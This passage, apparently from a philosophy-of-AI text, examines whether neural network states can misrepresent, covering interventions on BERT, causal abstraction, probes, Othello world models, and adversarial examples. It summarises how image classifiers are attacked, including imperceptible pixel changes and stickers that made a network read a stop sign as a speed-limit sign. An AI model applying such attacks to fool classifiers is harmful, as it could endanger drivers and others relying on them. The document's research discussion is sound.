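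### Which changes support the claim

Suppose that BERT first gives "grammatical" a probability of 0.30 for Harding's sentence. If the probability stays at 0.30 after the intervention, or falls, the researcher has no support for the claim that this state caused the mistake. A rise to 0.80 is what we would expect if it did. But the intervention might also have made the model more likely to accept any sentence at all. Comparisons with other sentences can separate these possibilities, as in the following invented results:

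| Sentence, and the word moved towards "noun" | "Grammatical" before | After, if the claim is right | After, if the model now accepts almost anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| John danced **waltzes** across the room | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Anna **waltzes** across the room | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| The **keys** is on the table | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.55 |

In the sentence about Anna, "waltzes" is a verb, so shifting the model's representation of it towards "noun" introduces a mistake and should make the model more likely to reject the sentence. In the sentence about the keys, the model already represents "keys" as a noun and the error is in subject-verb agreement, so shifting the representation further towards "noun" should make no difference. If all three probabilities rise, the first result is weak evidence about parts of speech. Harding also recommends comparing an intervention with random changes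 of the same size.

### Probes, side effects and true labels

The model's later layers may read the activations differently from the researcher's probe. In that case, the intervention could move the probe's reading from 0.2 to 0.9 without changing anything the later layers use, and the researcher would miss a real misrepresentation. Harding therefore requires the conditions to hold for every successful probe that plausibly reads the property the way the later layers do. Nobody can check every such probe, so she suggests training several and treating them as a sample.

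It is also unclear which probes are plausible. Many researchers use only linear probes and prefer the smallest one that succeeds. A very powerful probe may learn to compute the property on its own, or memorise the answer for each word. To check for memorisation, researchers can assign the words random labels and see whether the same kind of probe learns those too.

Side effects are a problem because the same activations carry information about many properties, and a researcher can control only for the ones she thinks of. Networks may also use properties that people have no name for. If two properties are closely correlated, it may be impossible to change one without the other, and Harding accepts that there may then be no fact about which one the state represents. Interventions in early layers are also hard to interpret, because the many later layers may compensate for the change or behave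 strangely when activations are outside their usual range.

More probes and better controls would reduce these problems, but the researcher would still have to set the standard of correctness. That means specifying, before running the test, the task, which outputs are better or worse, and the true label. Suppose the developers wanted the model to predict the first reactions of hurried readers, most of whom reject the sentence about John. "Ungrammatical" would then be the better output, and the same intervention would make the output worse. So the activations would misrepresent the word when the task is to judge grammar, but not when it is to predict hurried readers' reactions.

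Harding deliberately stipulates the task to avoid the question of whether a network's states have content independently of our interpretation. Theories that derive a task from training are meant to answer that question, and her test does not replace them. Yetman objects that representation explains less when it is tied to one task. A map of Toronto helps explain how someone gets from any part of the city to any other, not just how they make one journey.

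The test does not solve the disjunction problem either. If the researcher enters "horse or cow at night" as the true label for a photograph of a cow at night, the horse detector's reading is correct, so there is no error to fix. Harding acknowledges that her criteria do little to explain what makes content determinate.

Harding's definition can also miss a false state. In the earlier example of a car whose two wrong figures cancelled out, correcting only the fuel reading would make the estimated range worse, so the definition would not count the reading as a misrepresentation even though it is too low. Harding says that incorrect representations usually, but not always, make performance worse. It therefore seems better to treat improvement after a correction as evidence that a state misrepresents than as the definition of misrepresentation.

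### Departures from a simpler algorithm

Harding's test needs a true label for the state under suspicion. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe an approach that gets this label from an algorithm. Their example is a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. It involves two pairs of objects, such as a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. The question is whether the relation within the first pair, "same" or "different", is also the relation within the second. A simple algorithm for this has three steps:

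1. Set B₁ to 1 if the shapes are the same, and to 0 if they are different.
2. Set B₂ to 1 if the faces are the same, and to 0 if they are different.
3. Answer "yes" if B₁ and B₂ are equal, and "no" otherwise.

A network might give the same answers without going through these steps. To test whether it goes through them, researchers change the network's activations and compare the effect with that of the corresponding change to the algorithm. Suppose the shapes match and the faces differ, so the answer is "no". Setting B₂ to 1 in the algorithm changes the answer to "yes". If some part of the network plays the same role as B₂, replacing that part's activations with those from a run in which the faces matched should also change the network's answer to "yes".

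The algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network if all such changes correspond:

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

Geiger and colleagues propose that a network implements an algorithm if there is a suitable translation from the network's activations to values of the algorithm's variables. Under this translation, the activations after an intervention on the network must match the values the algorithm computes after the corresponding change. In one trained network, researchers could not match the algorithm's variables B₁ and B₂ to separate groups of units, but found them after rotating the space of activations, which means describing the same activations along different axes.

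Suppose a network follows the algorithm on 999 out of 1,000 combinations of shapes and faces. In the remaining one, a smile next to a smirk puts the part that does the job of B₂ into the state it normally takes when two faces match, and the network gives the wrong answer. Geiger and colleagues think it is natural to say that this part misrepresents the two faces as the same. Its state is wrong by the standard of the algorithm, which sets B₂ to 0 for these faces.

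### The exact-fit objection

Geiger and colleagues raise an objection to this themselves. We could replace B₂ with a variable that takes the value 1 if the faces are the same or if they are this particular smile and smirk. This more complicated algorithm fits the network in all 1,000 cases, and under it the network has made no mistake. By their own definition, the network strictly speaking implements this algorithm rather than the simpler one. This is the disjunction problem again, applied to algorithms instead of causes. In the extreme case, we could treat the network itself as the algorithm. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that any circuit counts as an interpretation of itself in this sense, though not a very useful one.

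They reply that the simpler algorithm may explain more, even though it fits less well. Researchers see only a sample of what a network does, and they usually want to know how it will handle new inputs or behave after more training. Tasks are also open-ended. If we think a child compares shapes and faces by the simple algorithm, we expect her to manage shapes and arrows too, once she can tell an upward arrow from a downward one. A list of exceptions among the first 1,000 cases would not help us predict the next one. Geiger and colleagues cite work in which finding such variables in language models helped predict how the models would perform on altered versions of a task. For instance, a model that checks whether a price lies between two numbers might be given prices in Turkish lira.

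This is a good reason to prefer the simple algorithm if the exceptions are isolated. But suppose the network treats every smile and smirk as the same, even on faces it has never processed. An algorithm that checks whether both mouths turn up, or both turn down, would then predict new cases better, and it is hardly more complicated. If we choose the algorithm that predicts best, the network made no error about the mouths. Anyone who still thinks it misrepresented the faces has to appeal to something else, such as what it was trained to detect. Causal abstraction is therefore a better basis for identifying occasional errors than systematic ones.

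### When every algorithm fits

The choice of translation creates a further problem. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if we allow any translation, however complicated, then any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that performs it. The abstraction covers interventions that use values the network and the algorithm can reach from actual inputs. The theorem has five assumptions:

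- It is possible to list the inputs one by one, as with strings of text.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activations would lead to each possible output.
- The network is large enough, and its layers are in a suitable order, for the steps of the algorithm to fit into it.
- The network gives the right output for every input.

Roughly speaking, the activations still contain all the information about the input, so a complicated enough translation can identify the input and move the activations to values that produce whatever output the algorithm requires. The translation then performs the computation that we were attributing to the network.

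Despite its last assumption, the theorem can apply to networks that make mistakes, because a "task" here is just a list of inputs and outputs, and we can put the network's mistakes on the list. Several algorithms then produce the wrong answer about the smile and the smirk. One of them sets B₂ to 1 and compares B₁ with B₂ properly. Another correctly sets B₂ to 0 and goes wrong only in the final step, for these two faces. If the other assumptions hold, each algorithm fits the network perfectly under some translation. The first contains a false intermediate state and the second only a false output, so we can't use unrestricted causal abstraction to determine which of these occurred. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that exact agreement under interventions does not determine where in a network each of an algorithm's variables is represented.

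Sutter and colleagues also showed that this can happen in practice. They used sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a competent language model should continue with "Juana". Using complicated translations, they matched a simple algorithm for this task perfectly to untrained language models with random weights. But when they tested a translation on names absent from its training data, it no longer worked well. This fits the view of Geiger and colleagues, who accept the theorem but argue that a claim about implementation can be true without explaining anything. They expect an algorithm to predict new cases only if the translation picks out states that the network relies on.

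One remedy is to allow only simple translations, such as linear ones, which multiply activations by weights and add the results. In the experiments with names, linear translations came close to a perfect match only for the fully trained model. But they would miss information that some networks appear to encode in more complicated ways. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated a translation to allow, and they call this problem the non-linear representation dilemma.

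Linear translations are not completely safe either, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features*. They consider the absurd rule that a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject a plural one, as in "The woman next to the counter are". No competent model of English follows this rule, but a model may have one direction in its activations that separates "man" from "woman" and another that makes plural verbs more likely. A linear translation can join the two, so that replacing the activations for "man" with those for "woman" changes "is" to "are". The researchers found such a translation for a real language model.

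They found a seemingly similar case in arithmetic. Adding 27 and 64 requires carrying a one, so switching off a model's supposed "carry" variable should change its answer from 91 to 81. The researchers found a linear translation that allowed such interventions in Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta. But when they removed the part of the activations that the translation used, the model's accuracy on additions fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Apparently the model hardly used that part for addition, although models can sometimes compensate for such damage.

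Sutter and colleagues suspect that probes can create the same illusion. In Harding's example, the direction a probe associates with nouns might make the output "grammatical" more likely, even if the model never uses it to identify nouns. Checking the readings of other probes might not reveal this, because a direction can influence the output without corresponding to any property of the input. The sentence about Anna would be a better check, since the intervention should make the model less likely to accept the sentence.

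### What an anti-representationalist can accept

Hutto and Myin could accept all of these results. They could agree that some of BERT's activations took values typical of verbs when it processed "waltzes", and that moving them to values typical of nouns repaired the output. They would only deny that the activations presented the word as a verb.

They could describe the network that compares faces in the same way. On the smile and the smirk, one part took a value that the simple algorithm doesn't allow. This is a miscomputation in Piccinini's content-free sense if the network is supposed to follow that algorithm. The proposal by Geiger and colleagues does not show that it is anything more, because they assume that the inputs and outputs already have content and ask how the states in between acquire theirs.

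Successful tests would still rule out some explanations that don't appeal to content. If correcting one state fixes the judgement about John's waltzes, has the opposite effect on the sentence about Anna and doesn't affect the sentence about the keys, it's no longer plausible that the model lacked information about parts of speech or that the fault was only in its last layer.

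## Adversarial misclassifications

Image classifiers make mistakes that people hardly ever make. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took photographs that a leading network of the time labelled correctly and changed the pixels by amounts too small for people to notice. The network then labelled a whole set of the altered pictures "ostrich", including one of a school bus. Engineers call an input altered like this an *adversarial example*, because someone chose the changes to cause a mistake.

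The errors depend on how the changes are chosen, not just on how much they alter the picture. Szegedy and colleagues also added random noise to pictures of handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and about half still got the right label. The adversarial digits looked almost normal, but the network they were made for misclassified every one. Some adversarial examples made for one network also fooled others, including networks trained on entirely different pictures, so the mistakes were not just specific to a single training run.

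In the best-known case, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*) changed the pixel values in a photograph of a panda by roughly the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record, and a network labelled the result a gibbon. Buckner (2020, *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*) gives the network's confidence in this label as 99.3 per cent.

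Their explanation is that many tiny changes can add up. Suppose a unit multiplies each of *n* input numbers by a weight of average size *m*, and each number changes by ε in whichever direction raises the total. The total then rises by εmn. With 150,000 numbers, weights of about 0.01 and changes of 1/255, it rises by about 5.9, which may be enough to change the label. Changes of the same size in random directions would mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by only about 0.015.

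Goodfellow and colleagues took adversarial errors to show that classifiers do not learn the concepts behind their labels. They compared the networks to a Potemkin village, which looks real only from the places where visitors usually stand. But the arithmetic doesn't settle this, because it explains how small changes to an input can alter its label without showing what the network was responding to in the first place.

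### Patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that photographs may contain faint patterns that predict their labels as reliably as ears or tails do. Training rewards a network for accuracy, so it doesn't favor the patterns that people use.

To make this precise, they treat a pattern as a function *f* that assigns a number to each picture *x*, and give two classes the labels *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. A pattern is *useful* if it goes with the label on average:

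E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ greater than 0.

It is *robustly useful* if this remains true after the worst alteration δ that the definition permits:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ greater than 0.

Suppose we want to tell stop signs from speed-limit signs. The outline of the sign might have a usefulness of 0.9, which an imperceptible alteration might lower by at most 0.1. A faint texture might have a usefulness of 0.3, which such an alteration could lower by 0.8, to −0.5, so that the texture would point to the wrong class. A network trained in the ordinary way will tend to use both patterns, because both help it classify unaltered photographs.

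The main experiment tested whether fragile patterns alone are enough to learn from:

1. Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on correctly labelled photographs.
2. They chose a new class for each photograph. In one version they chose it at random, and in the other they followed a fixed rule, under which, for instance, every dog might become a cat.
3. They altered each photograph slightly, so that the network put it in the new class.
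4. They gave the altered photograph the new label. To a person, the resulting collection looks like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels.
5. They trained new networks on this collection and tested them on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

They did this with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and with a selection of classes from the larger ImageNet collection. The new networks classified the unaltered test photographs with the following accuracy:

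| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet selection |
|---|---|---|
| Normal photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, new labels chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would be 10 per cent accurate on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most surprising, because there the visible shapes were consistently paired with the wrong label. A network that had learned only from those shapes would label a normal photograph of a dog "cat" and get almost everything wrong. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that the alterations contained patterns that also occur in normal photographs and predict their correct labels.

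This would also explain why one adversarial example can fool several networks, since networks trained on similar photographs are likely to learn the same fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues checked this with five network designs. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned most from the relabelled photographs.

If "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (Ilyas et al., 2019) is right, a network that labels an altered image of a dog "cat" is responding to a feature that really does correlate with cats. The paper describes adversarial examples as a human phenomenon because the label looks absurd only by a standard of similarity that people chose.

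### Objections to the experiment

The new labels came from a network trained on correct labels, and *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, a comment in the online journal *Distill*, raises the possibility that some of what that network had learned may have leaked into the new training set. Engineers call it *distillation* when one network learns to do what another does by training on its answers. Ilyas and colleagues replied that their result holds across different network designs, so the second network can't simply have recovered the first one's weights. If the objection is that the second network learned to use the same patterns as the first, they agree, since that was their hypothesis. This seems a good reply. Distillation explains how the information reached the second network, but the information was still accurate enough to classify photographs that neither network had trained on.

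Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that exploit faults in one classifier and do not correspond to any pattern in the data. These examples do not transfer to other networks, and a network trained on them does not learn to classify normal photographs. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist. They claim only that useful but fragile patterns are one cause of adversarial examples, which will persist as long as training allows networks to use those patterns.

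Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether the patterns are useful for anything other than learning from labels. They built training sets containing mainly robust or mainly fragile patterns, and used them with ordinary training on labels and with three methods that learn from pictures without labels, for example by filling in missing patches. They then compared how accurately each resulting network classified pictures with the accuracy the same method gave on normal photographs. On CIFAR-10, the robust patterns gave at least 79 per cent of the normal accuracy with every method. The fragile patterns did well with labels, but gave as little as 31 per cent of the normal accuracy with the other methods.

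Li and colleagues conclude that fragile patterns are shortcuts for one kind of training and not real features of the objects. That may be too strong, because learning to fill in missing patches depends on different information from learning to predict labels, and a pattern that doesn't help with the first task can still correlate with the label. But their result counts against the idea that networks have discovered a deep fact about cats that people can't see.

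### Interference between features

More recent work looks for a cause in how networks store information. A layer with 500 units can respond to far more than 500 kinds of thing, because it can represent each feature by a pattern across many units and let the patterns overlap. Researchers call this *superposition*. Its disadvantage is that activating one feature also slightly changes the apparent level of others. If *aⱼ* is the activation of feature *j* and *vⱼ* is its direction, scaled to length 1, the level that later layers read off is

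aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ),

where the sum covers all the other features. Each term is another feature's activation multiplied by its overlap with feature *j*.

Suppose a network outputs "stop sign" if the level of its stop-sign feature is above 0.5. In an ordinary photograph of a stop sign, the feature's own activation is 1. Only a few other features are active, and their effects nearly cancel, so the level stays close to 1. Now suppose an alteration activates 20 other features at 0.5, each with an overlap of −0.1 with the stop-sign feature. Together they subtract 1, so the level falls to about 0 and the network outputs something else. The 20 features need not be related to stop signs or to the new label.

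Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this idea on small networks that had to store up to 100 features in 20 units. Networks with more superposition were easier to fool, and superposition fell when Gorton and Lewis trained networks to resist alterations. In a real image classifier, they could test only whether this training reduced superposition, and only with an indirect measure. Altered pictures activated more features in the classifier than normal pictures did. In its last stage, the average rose from about 126 for normal pictures to about 351 for the stronger of two kinds of alteration.

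Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, produced more direct evidence. In a simple artificial task, they gave a network as many dimensions as there were classes, so that no features had to overlap. They tried 1,000 times to create an adversarial example and never succeeded. When the network had fewer dimensions, they could predict from the overlaps which alterations would work. The overlaps also explained transfer between networks. When the training data forced different networks into the same arrangement of features, 98 per cent of the examples made for one network fooled another, compared with only 5 per cent when the data left the arrangement free.

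Stevinson and colleagues also tested image classifiers. An alteration that made a network label a truck as a car also lowered its score for "horse" and raised its score for "ship", in line with the overlaps between those classes. When they compressed the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two dimensions, the correlation between the predicted and actual side effects on other classes' scores was 0.89. With ten dimensions it was only 0.16, which suggests that interference matters less when a network has enough dimensions to keep its classes apart. They claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, but not that it is necessary.

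The difference between this account and that of Ilyas and colleagues matters for content. Ilyas and colleagues hold that an alteration adds a pattern that normally goes with the wrong label, whereas on the interference account it may add no such pattern and only cause a combination of features that normal photographs never produce. Both mechanisms could operate in the same network.

### Lens flares

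Buckner thinks philosophers have met part of this problem before, in Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue". Goodman invented the word for things that are green before a certain date or blue after it. Every emerald examined before that date was both green and grue, so the evidence fitted both descriptions equally well, much as it does in the disjunction problem. W. V. Quine suggested that evolution made us prefer "green" by making us notice similarities that helped our ancestors survive. Networks don't share this history, so they may use patterns that seem as odd to us as "grue". Buckner argues that this oddness is not a good enough reason to dismiss the patterns, and some sciences might even make faster progress with them.

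But a pattern can help with prediction without being a feature of the objects we want to know about. Buckner's alternative is that some of the patterns are *artefacts*, which arise from the interaction between an instrument and the world. When a photographer points a camera towards the sun, the picture may show bright spots that weren't in the scene. This lens flare isn't random, because its position depends on where the sun is. Buckner's other example is the Gibbs phenomenon. When engineers approximate a sudden jump in a signal by adding smooth waves together, the result overshoots next to the jump. The overshoot isn't in the original signal, but it reliably indicates where the jump is.

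An artefact misleads only someone who doesn't know where it comes from. A person can mistake a lens flare for a lamp, but can also use it correctly to work out the position of the sun. Buckner therefore calls for a theory of the artefacts that neural networks produce, so that researchers can decide which ones to remove and which to use. If a fragile pattern turns out to be an artefact, we can tell whether the state that responds to it is wrong only if we know what the rest of the network uses that state for, as well as whether the pattern is "really there".

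### One misread stop sign

In 2017 a team at the University of Michigan put coloured stickers on a stop sign. A network then classified it as a 45-mile-an-hour speed-limit sign, as the computing magazine Communications of the ACM later reported. The output was plainly wrong by the standards of road safety, but it is harder to say whether a state inside the network was false.

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, discuss a similar device. Engineers train a network on two piles of photographs, one with stop signs and one without, until a light blinks for the first pile only. Someone who dislikes talk of content might say that the blinking doesn't mean anything and is just good evidence of a stop sign. Cappelen and Dever reply that even this assumes too much. We know from the training only that the device responds to some property, which they call S, that most photographs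 in the first pile have and most in the second lack. S may be so complicated that no human language has an expression for it. Two networks trained on the same photographs can classify new ones differently, in which case they must be responding to different properties.

On this description, the stickers show that the device was detecting S all along and that a stop sign can lack S, so they don't cause a misclassification. We can call the result a mistake only if we have already assumed that the device is a stop-sign detector.

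Cappelen and Dever use this to argue against replacing content with evidence. They think a coincidence between S and stop signs in the training photographs gives us no reason to trust the device on new ones, though they don't claim the argument is conclusive. The argument seems to underestimate ordinary testing. If the device is right about thousands of photographs it was not trained on, we have good evidence that S goes with stop signs under similar conditions. A fuel gauge that goes wrong near a strong magnet is still good evidence of the fuel level when no magnet is nearby.

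In their own view, what an output means depends on facts outside the network, including its causal history. They adapt Saul Kripke's theory of names, on which a name refers to whatever was at the start of the chain of uses that led to ours. The blinking light could mean "stop sign" because the network was trained on photographs that people had sorted by whether they showed stop signs. The network would then really have misclassified the stickered sign, whatever S is. This is plausible for the output, but people did not label the network's internal states.

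Consider the state that is normally high when there is a stop sign in the photograph, and suppose that it is low for the stickered sign. Whether it is false depends on what its level indicates, and in one case also on how the stickers work. They might cover up or cancel the patterns that usually go with stop signs, or they might leave those patterns in place and cause interference:

| What the level of the state indicates | If the stickers remove the patterns | If the patterns remain and other features interfere |
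|---|---|---|
| Whether there is a stop sign | False | False |
| Whether the photograph has the patterns that predicted "stop sign" in training | Correct | False |
| Nothing, because the state has only a mathematical description | Neither true nor false | Neither true nor false |

The second row shows why the cause of adversarial examples matters to the philosophical question. If the cause is interference, a fooled network's state is wrong about the patterns as well as the world, not just about the world, as people sometimes suggest. Relabelled training can help identify the cause. If networks trained on a set of altered pictures learn to classify normal ones, the alterations carried patterns that predict labels. If they learn nothing, as with Nakkiran's examples, the alterations probably exploited a fault in the original network.

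The choice between the first two rows depends on what gives the state its content. As with the network that uses grass to recognise horses, Neander's theory favours the patterns and Millikan's favours the stop sign.

*Adversarial training* can also change the training history in a way that favours "stop sign" as the content. Developers add altered pictures to the training set and give them the labels of the originals. In these pictures the fragile patterns indicate a different label from the sign itself, and the network gets a lower loss for following the sign. "Stop sign" then fits the history better than "has the fragile patterns". In an early experiment on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues found that such training reduced the error rate on altered pictures from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent.

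Adversarial training has not solved the problem. It often makes networks less accurate on normal photographs, and it covers only the kinds of alteration that the developers thought of. Ilyas and colleagues had found that networks could become more resistant simply by training on pictures with most of the fragile patterns removed. But when Li and colleagues used stronger attacks on networks trained this way, little of the resistance remained. In a 2026 conference paper, Stevinson and colleagues still write that researchers can reliably produce adversarial examples. A sceptic can therefore say that even after adversarial training, a state indicates only a less fragile set of patterns.

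How the network uses the state is further evidence of what it indicates. Suppose a driving system uses the same state to decide whether to brake, to predict whether other cars will brake, and to record a junction on its map. The presence of a stop sign would make all three responses appropriate, but nothing about a faint texture would. A classifier that only outputs a label provides no such evidence. Harding's intervention to correct the state would help show that the state caused the error. But it would set the state to the level that stop signs normally produce, which is the same whether the state indicates stop signs or patterns, so a successful correction would not show which of the two the state indicates.

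None of this rules out the third row, since someone who agrees with Egan can still say that "stop sign" is only a gloss on the mathematics. The interference explanation consists of overlaps and sums, which may even seem to support this view, but it also has to pick out which of the many sums matters. Stevinson and colleagues identify the directions by the classes they stand for, and describe the result as the effect of one class's direction on another's. Someone using only the mathematics could replace each class name with a number, but would then find it hard to explain why different networks develop similar overlaps. Stevinson and colleagues explain these similarities by the resemblance between some classes, such as cats and dogs.

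### Do the same alterations affect people?

The stop-sign reading would be easier to accept if people made similar mistakes, because we already think people's perceptions and beliefs can be false. Three studies suggest that people are sensitive to some of the same alterations.

Buckner describes a 2018 study in which Elsayed and colleagues developed a way to alter photographs to mislead people who see them only briefly. In one example, people often answered "dog" when shown a slightly altered photograph of a cat. The effect depended on the limited viewing time.

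Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people adversarial pictures, many of which looked like meaningless patterns, and asked them to pick the label that a computer would give. For most of the pictures, people chose the network's label at a rate well above chance. Buckner reports that Zhou and Firestone suggest the networks are good models of how people judge similarity, but cannot distinguish what something looks like from what it is, which nobody had trained them to do.

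In 2023, Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit. They showed people two altered versions of the same photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, though the photograph showed something else. People tended to choose the version whose alteration made networks more likely to classify it as a cat.

These results don't necessarily mean that anybody was fooled. Suppose that 100 people look at two versions of a photograph of a vase, and 60 of them choose the one altered towards "cat", when guessing would give about 50. The alteration may have affected their choices, but all 100 can still be sure that they are looking at a vase. Someone can also guess that a computer would call a striped pattern a school bus without believing that it is one. Only the first study comes close to showing false beliefs, and even there, people who have to answer quickly may give answers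 they don't believe.

People and networks, then, are both sensitive to certain patterns. This is weak evidence that the network misrepresents the sign, because all three readings of the misread sign allow for it. If the network's state is about patterns, people may also have states that respond to those patterns. If the state has only a mathematical description, part of the human visual system may compute something similar.

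Human perception also responds to some of the trivial alterations that make networks misclassify images, yet people still see pandas. A state can evidently be about an object while being sensitive to faint patterns that have little to do with it. This weakens the argument, made by some people, that a network's states can't be about pandas or stop signs because states that were about them wouldn't change in response to such alterations.

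The remaining difference is that a person's mistake also affects what they do and expect next. A driver who glimpses the stickered stop sign and takes it for a speed limit sign will keep going, expect the cars behind to do the same, and be surprised when someone crosses in front. All of this is evidence of what the driver believed. Most of this evidence does not exist for a network that only outputs a label.

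## False states in a network's model of a board or a map

With the misread stop sign, we could not say whether an internal state was false until we had decided what it indicated. This is easier in a board game like Othello, where the moves so far determine what is on every square. A researcher can work out the true position at each step and compare it with the position that the network's activations seem to show. Unlike in the Warsaw example, there is no gap between the text and the facts, since the text is a list of moves that fixes the position. And because the board has 64 squares, a mistake about one of them should lead only to particular wrong moves.

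### Structure and target

A board or a map seems to represent by its structure. On a map, if one town lies between two others, its dot lies between their dots. Williams explains that, on theories of *structural representation*, internal states represent things at least partly because we can pair the states with the things so that relations among the states preserve a pattern of relations among the things. The two sets of relations can differ in kind. In a rat's hippocampus, for example, each "place cell" is most active in a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together, so their joint activity reflects the distance between places. In some models of route planning, the brain uses these links between cells to find the shortest way to a goal.

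Such similarities are easy to find, so they can't be enough for content. Williams borrows an example from Shea in which neurons differ in colour. Their shades might happen to match some pattern in the animal's surroundings, but nothing in the brain responds to the shades. Defenders of structural representation therefore require that the structure affect the system's processing, and that success at some task depend on how well the structure matches the relevant things.

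In *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* (1996), the philosopher Robert Cummins distinguished a representation's content, which is what it shows, from its *target*, which is what the system applies it to. If a walker in York follows a map of Bath by mistake, the map's content is the layout of Bath, which it may show perfectly, but its target is York. The error is the mismatch between the two. In a network that models a board, the target would be the current position, and the content would be whichever position the activations match.

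This account allows for error without the usual form of the disjunction problem. A map's content depends on its structure, not on what caused its use, so a map of Bath does not mean "Bath or York" when someone uses it in York. But something must still determine the target, and the usual candidate is again a function. The pairing between activations and squares must also stay the same from game to game. If we could change it whenever the network failed, the exact-fit objection would apply again, and no position would ever be wrong.

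### Learning Othello from lists of moves

Othello players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour, so a move can alter many squares besides the one where the new disc is placed.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network to continue lists of Othello moves. They gave it no board or rules, only an arbitrary token for each of the 60 squares on which players can place a disc. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its preferred next move was illegal in only 0.01 per cent of cases, compared with 93 per cent before training. The network had not simply memorised games, since its error rate on ordinary games was still only 0.02 per cent when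 no training game began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

Legal moves alone are weak evidence that a network has an internal model of the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high. A program that picks columns at random stores no information about the board, but more than 99 per cent of its moves are legal because columns are rarely full.

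Li and colleagues trained probes to decode each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20 per cent of squares. Slightly more complicated, nonlinear probes misclassified only 1.7 per cent at the best layer, compared with 26 per cent in an untrained network. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that the nonlinear probe itself may have computed the board.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed this worry by changing the labels. They trained linear probes on the same network to decode whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. At the best layer, these probes classified 99.6 per cent of squares correctly, compared with about 75 per cent for linear probes trained to decode black and white. The result is also a reason for caution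 in assigning content to a network's states, because the researchers' first guess at what these states distinguished was wrong.

### Implanting a false board

To find out whether the network uses the decoded board, Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe read one square differently. Four squares in a row show what should happen. Suppose that C2 and F2 are empty, and that D2 and E2 between them hold discs of the player about to move. If we ignore all other lines on the board, neither C2 nor F2 is a legal move, since there is nothing to trap. Changing the state for one or both discs to "opponent's" should have the following effects, if the network works out its moves from the altered board:

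| Squares changed to "opponent's" | C2 | F2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Illegal | Illegal |
| D2 | Legal | Illegal |
| E2 | Illegal | Legal |
| D2 and E2 | Illegal | Illegal |

Li and colleagues tried this with single squares in 1,000 positions. They compared the *N* legal moves on the altered board with the network's top *N* predictions, and counted the legal moves it missed and the illegal moves it included. Measured against the altered board, the predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors without the intervention and 0.12 with it. In another 1,000 positions, which no legal game could reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Nanda and colleagues got similar results more simply, by adding the probe's direction for "mine" or "opponent's" to the activations.

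In one example, Li and colleagues flipped a disc at one layer, but by the next layer the probe read the original colour again. The later layers still had access to unaltered activations from earlier moves, so the researchers repeated the change at each subsequent layer until the false value stayed.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the network to a crow that sits out of sight of an Othello game and calls out legal moves. Someone finds two sorts of seeds on its perch, arranged in a grid that matches the discs on the board. If we swap one seed and the crow then calls out a move that would be legal only on the altered grid, it must be using the seeds. The same reasoning applies to the network and its activations. Success on positions that legal play can't reach also suggests that the network uses the state of each square in a general way, since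 it can't have learned how games continue from those positions.

If the activations have content, that content can be false, which is enough to meet the requirement that error be possible. It doesn't matter much that an experimenter caused the error. A fuel gauge on an empty tank still gives a false reading if someone pushes the needle to "full". But the implanted board doesn't show that the network ever gets into such a state on its own. To explain the network's ordinary mistakes by misrepresentation, we need false boards that nobody implanted.

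### False boards that nobody implanted

Nanda and colleagues found something like this in the second half of games. In a growing share of positions, their probes could not read a fully correct board from any layer. From about the thirtieth move, the network also often computed the correct set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board. This happened even when the researchers checked only the squares needed to make each legal move possible.

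These may be cases of a false state with a correct output. Late in the game, most of the few empty squares are legal moves, so the network may be able to predict moves by a simpler method that doesn't need the whole board. The researchers leave open whether the network doesn't need a perfect board this late or has trouble computing one. Interventions after the thirtieth move reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network still uses the board to some extent. But an error about a square can't explain a wrong move if it doesn't affect which moves the network predicts.

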